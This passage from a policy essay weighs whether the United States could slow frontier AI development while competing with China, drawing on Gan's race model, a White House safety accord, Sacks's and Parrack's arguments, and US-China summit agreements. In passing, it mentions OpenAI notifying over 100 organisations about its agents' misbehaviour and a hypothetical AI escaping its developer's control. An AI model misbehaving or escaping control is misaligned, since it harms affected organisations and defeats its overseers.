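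Full openness would remove the incentive to race, because no lab could get ahead if every lab published its discoveries immediately. In Gan's model, labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. But Chinese labs would get the discoveries too, and the model leaves out foreign rivals. That omission matters a great deal, because a rule that added 51 months to an American takeoff would cause a delay more than eight times as long as a six-month lead.

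American AI companies have one common agreement, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

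In Gan's model, such audits can reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work, but the labs use part of the added safety to go faster. When Gan raises the share of compute every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs increase their research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, still far above the 6% under a common rule.

### Whether the United States can afford it

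David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, makes the case against regulation in terms of the race. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he warns that an AI regulator would make companies queue for approval and "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which would not accept the same limits. (The DMV is the office where Americans get driving licences, often after a long wait.)

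Sacks's objection fits some rules better than others. A company waiting for permission to release a model could still use it for its own research, and Chinese companies would have to wait longer to distil it. The company would lose sales, but its lead over China might lengthen. His objection is stronger against a waiting period, which stops the company from using its best model for research.

Writing for Forethought, Parrack argues that the United States can slow down because its real advantage is in chips, not in a few months of research. A steadier pace might not even delay progress much. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. Going more steadily might have prevented some of these setbacks.

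That comparison is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows which accidents a slower OpenAI would have avoided. The company's setbacks may have delayed it as much as a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would, without allowing the planned safety work that a deliberate delay would.

Parrack also thinks pacing would give companies time to protect their models from theft. Losing some weeks for this is reasonable, because a company that gives up four weeks to prevent the theft of a model could keep several months of lead it would otherwise lose.

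His main argument is that a leading American lab with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival, and the same share of it going to research, could cut its research compute by about 70% and still match the rival's pace. It could use the freed compute for safety, security and customers. It could instead use twice as much compute for research as its rival and slowly extend its lead.

As a rough estimate from Gan's equation, cutting research compute by 70% would lengthen an 18-month takeoff by about eight months, to 26. The United States would still have its six-month lead at the end, and if it also used that lead to slow down, the total delay would be about 14 months.

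Fourteen months is within the year or two that Amodei wants, but far short of the many years that Lifland thinks necessary. In Gan's model, a shared delay of up to 12 months reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, a large improvement that still leaves a terrible risk. The fourteen-month figure also assumes that China doesn't pool its chips, get more of them or steal an American model. If any of those happened, the United States would have less room for delay and might not find out until it had delayed too long.

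Parrack argues that even if Chinese AI caught up, the United States would have nine times as much compute for running AI. It could set several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker and still have more AI workers than China in the rest of its economy. This is reassuring about cyberattacks if the strength of a defence is roughly proportional to the number of defenders, but less so if one attack could succeed before they reacted.

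### What the United States and China have agreed

If both countries observed the same waiting period, the one ahead would not have to give up much of its lead. They have begun to talk but have not agreed to anything like that.

When Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". Amodei welcomed the channel. It could help if an AI system escaped its developer's control and the other country mistook the result for an attack, but it doesn't slow anyone's research.

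The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into exactly what it means. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

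EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the Shenzhen meeting to oppose global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. Xi may be sincere, but he gives up little by taking this position while China is behind, since a joint slowdown would hold back American research as well as Chinese.

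Days before the summit, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new limits will strain relations. Amodei proposes both export controls and cooperation, which may be hard to combine. The controls give the United States more time to slow down safely, but also give China reason to suspect that any joint slowdown is meant to keep it behind.

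A shared waiting period would also be hard to check. Each country would need something like Amodei's embedded evaluators inside the other's laboratories to see which models researchers were using. The reported results of the two summits include no inspections.
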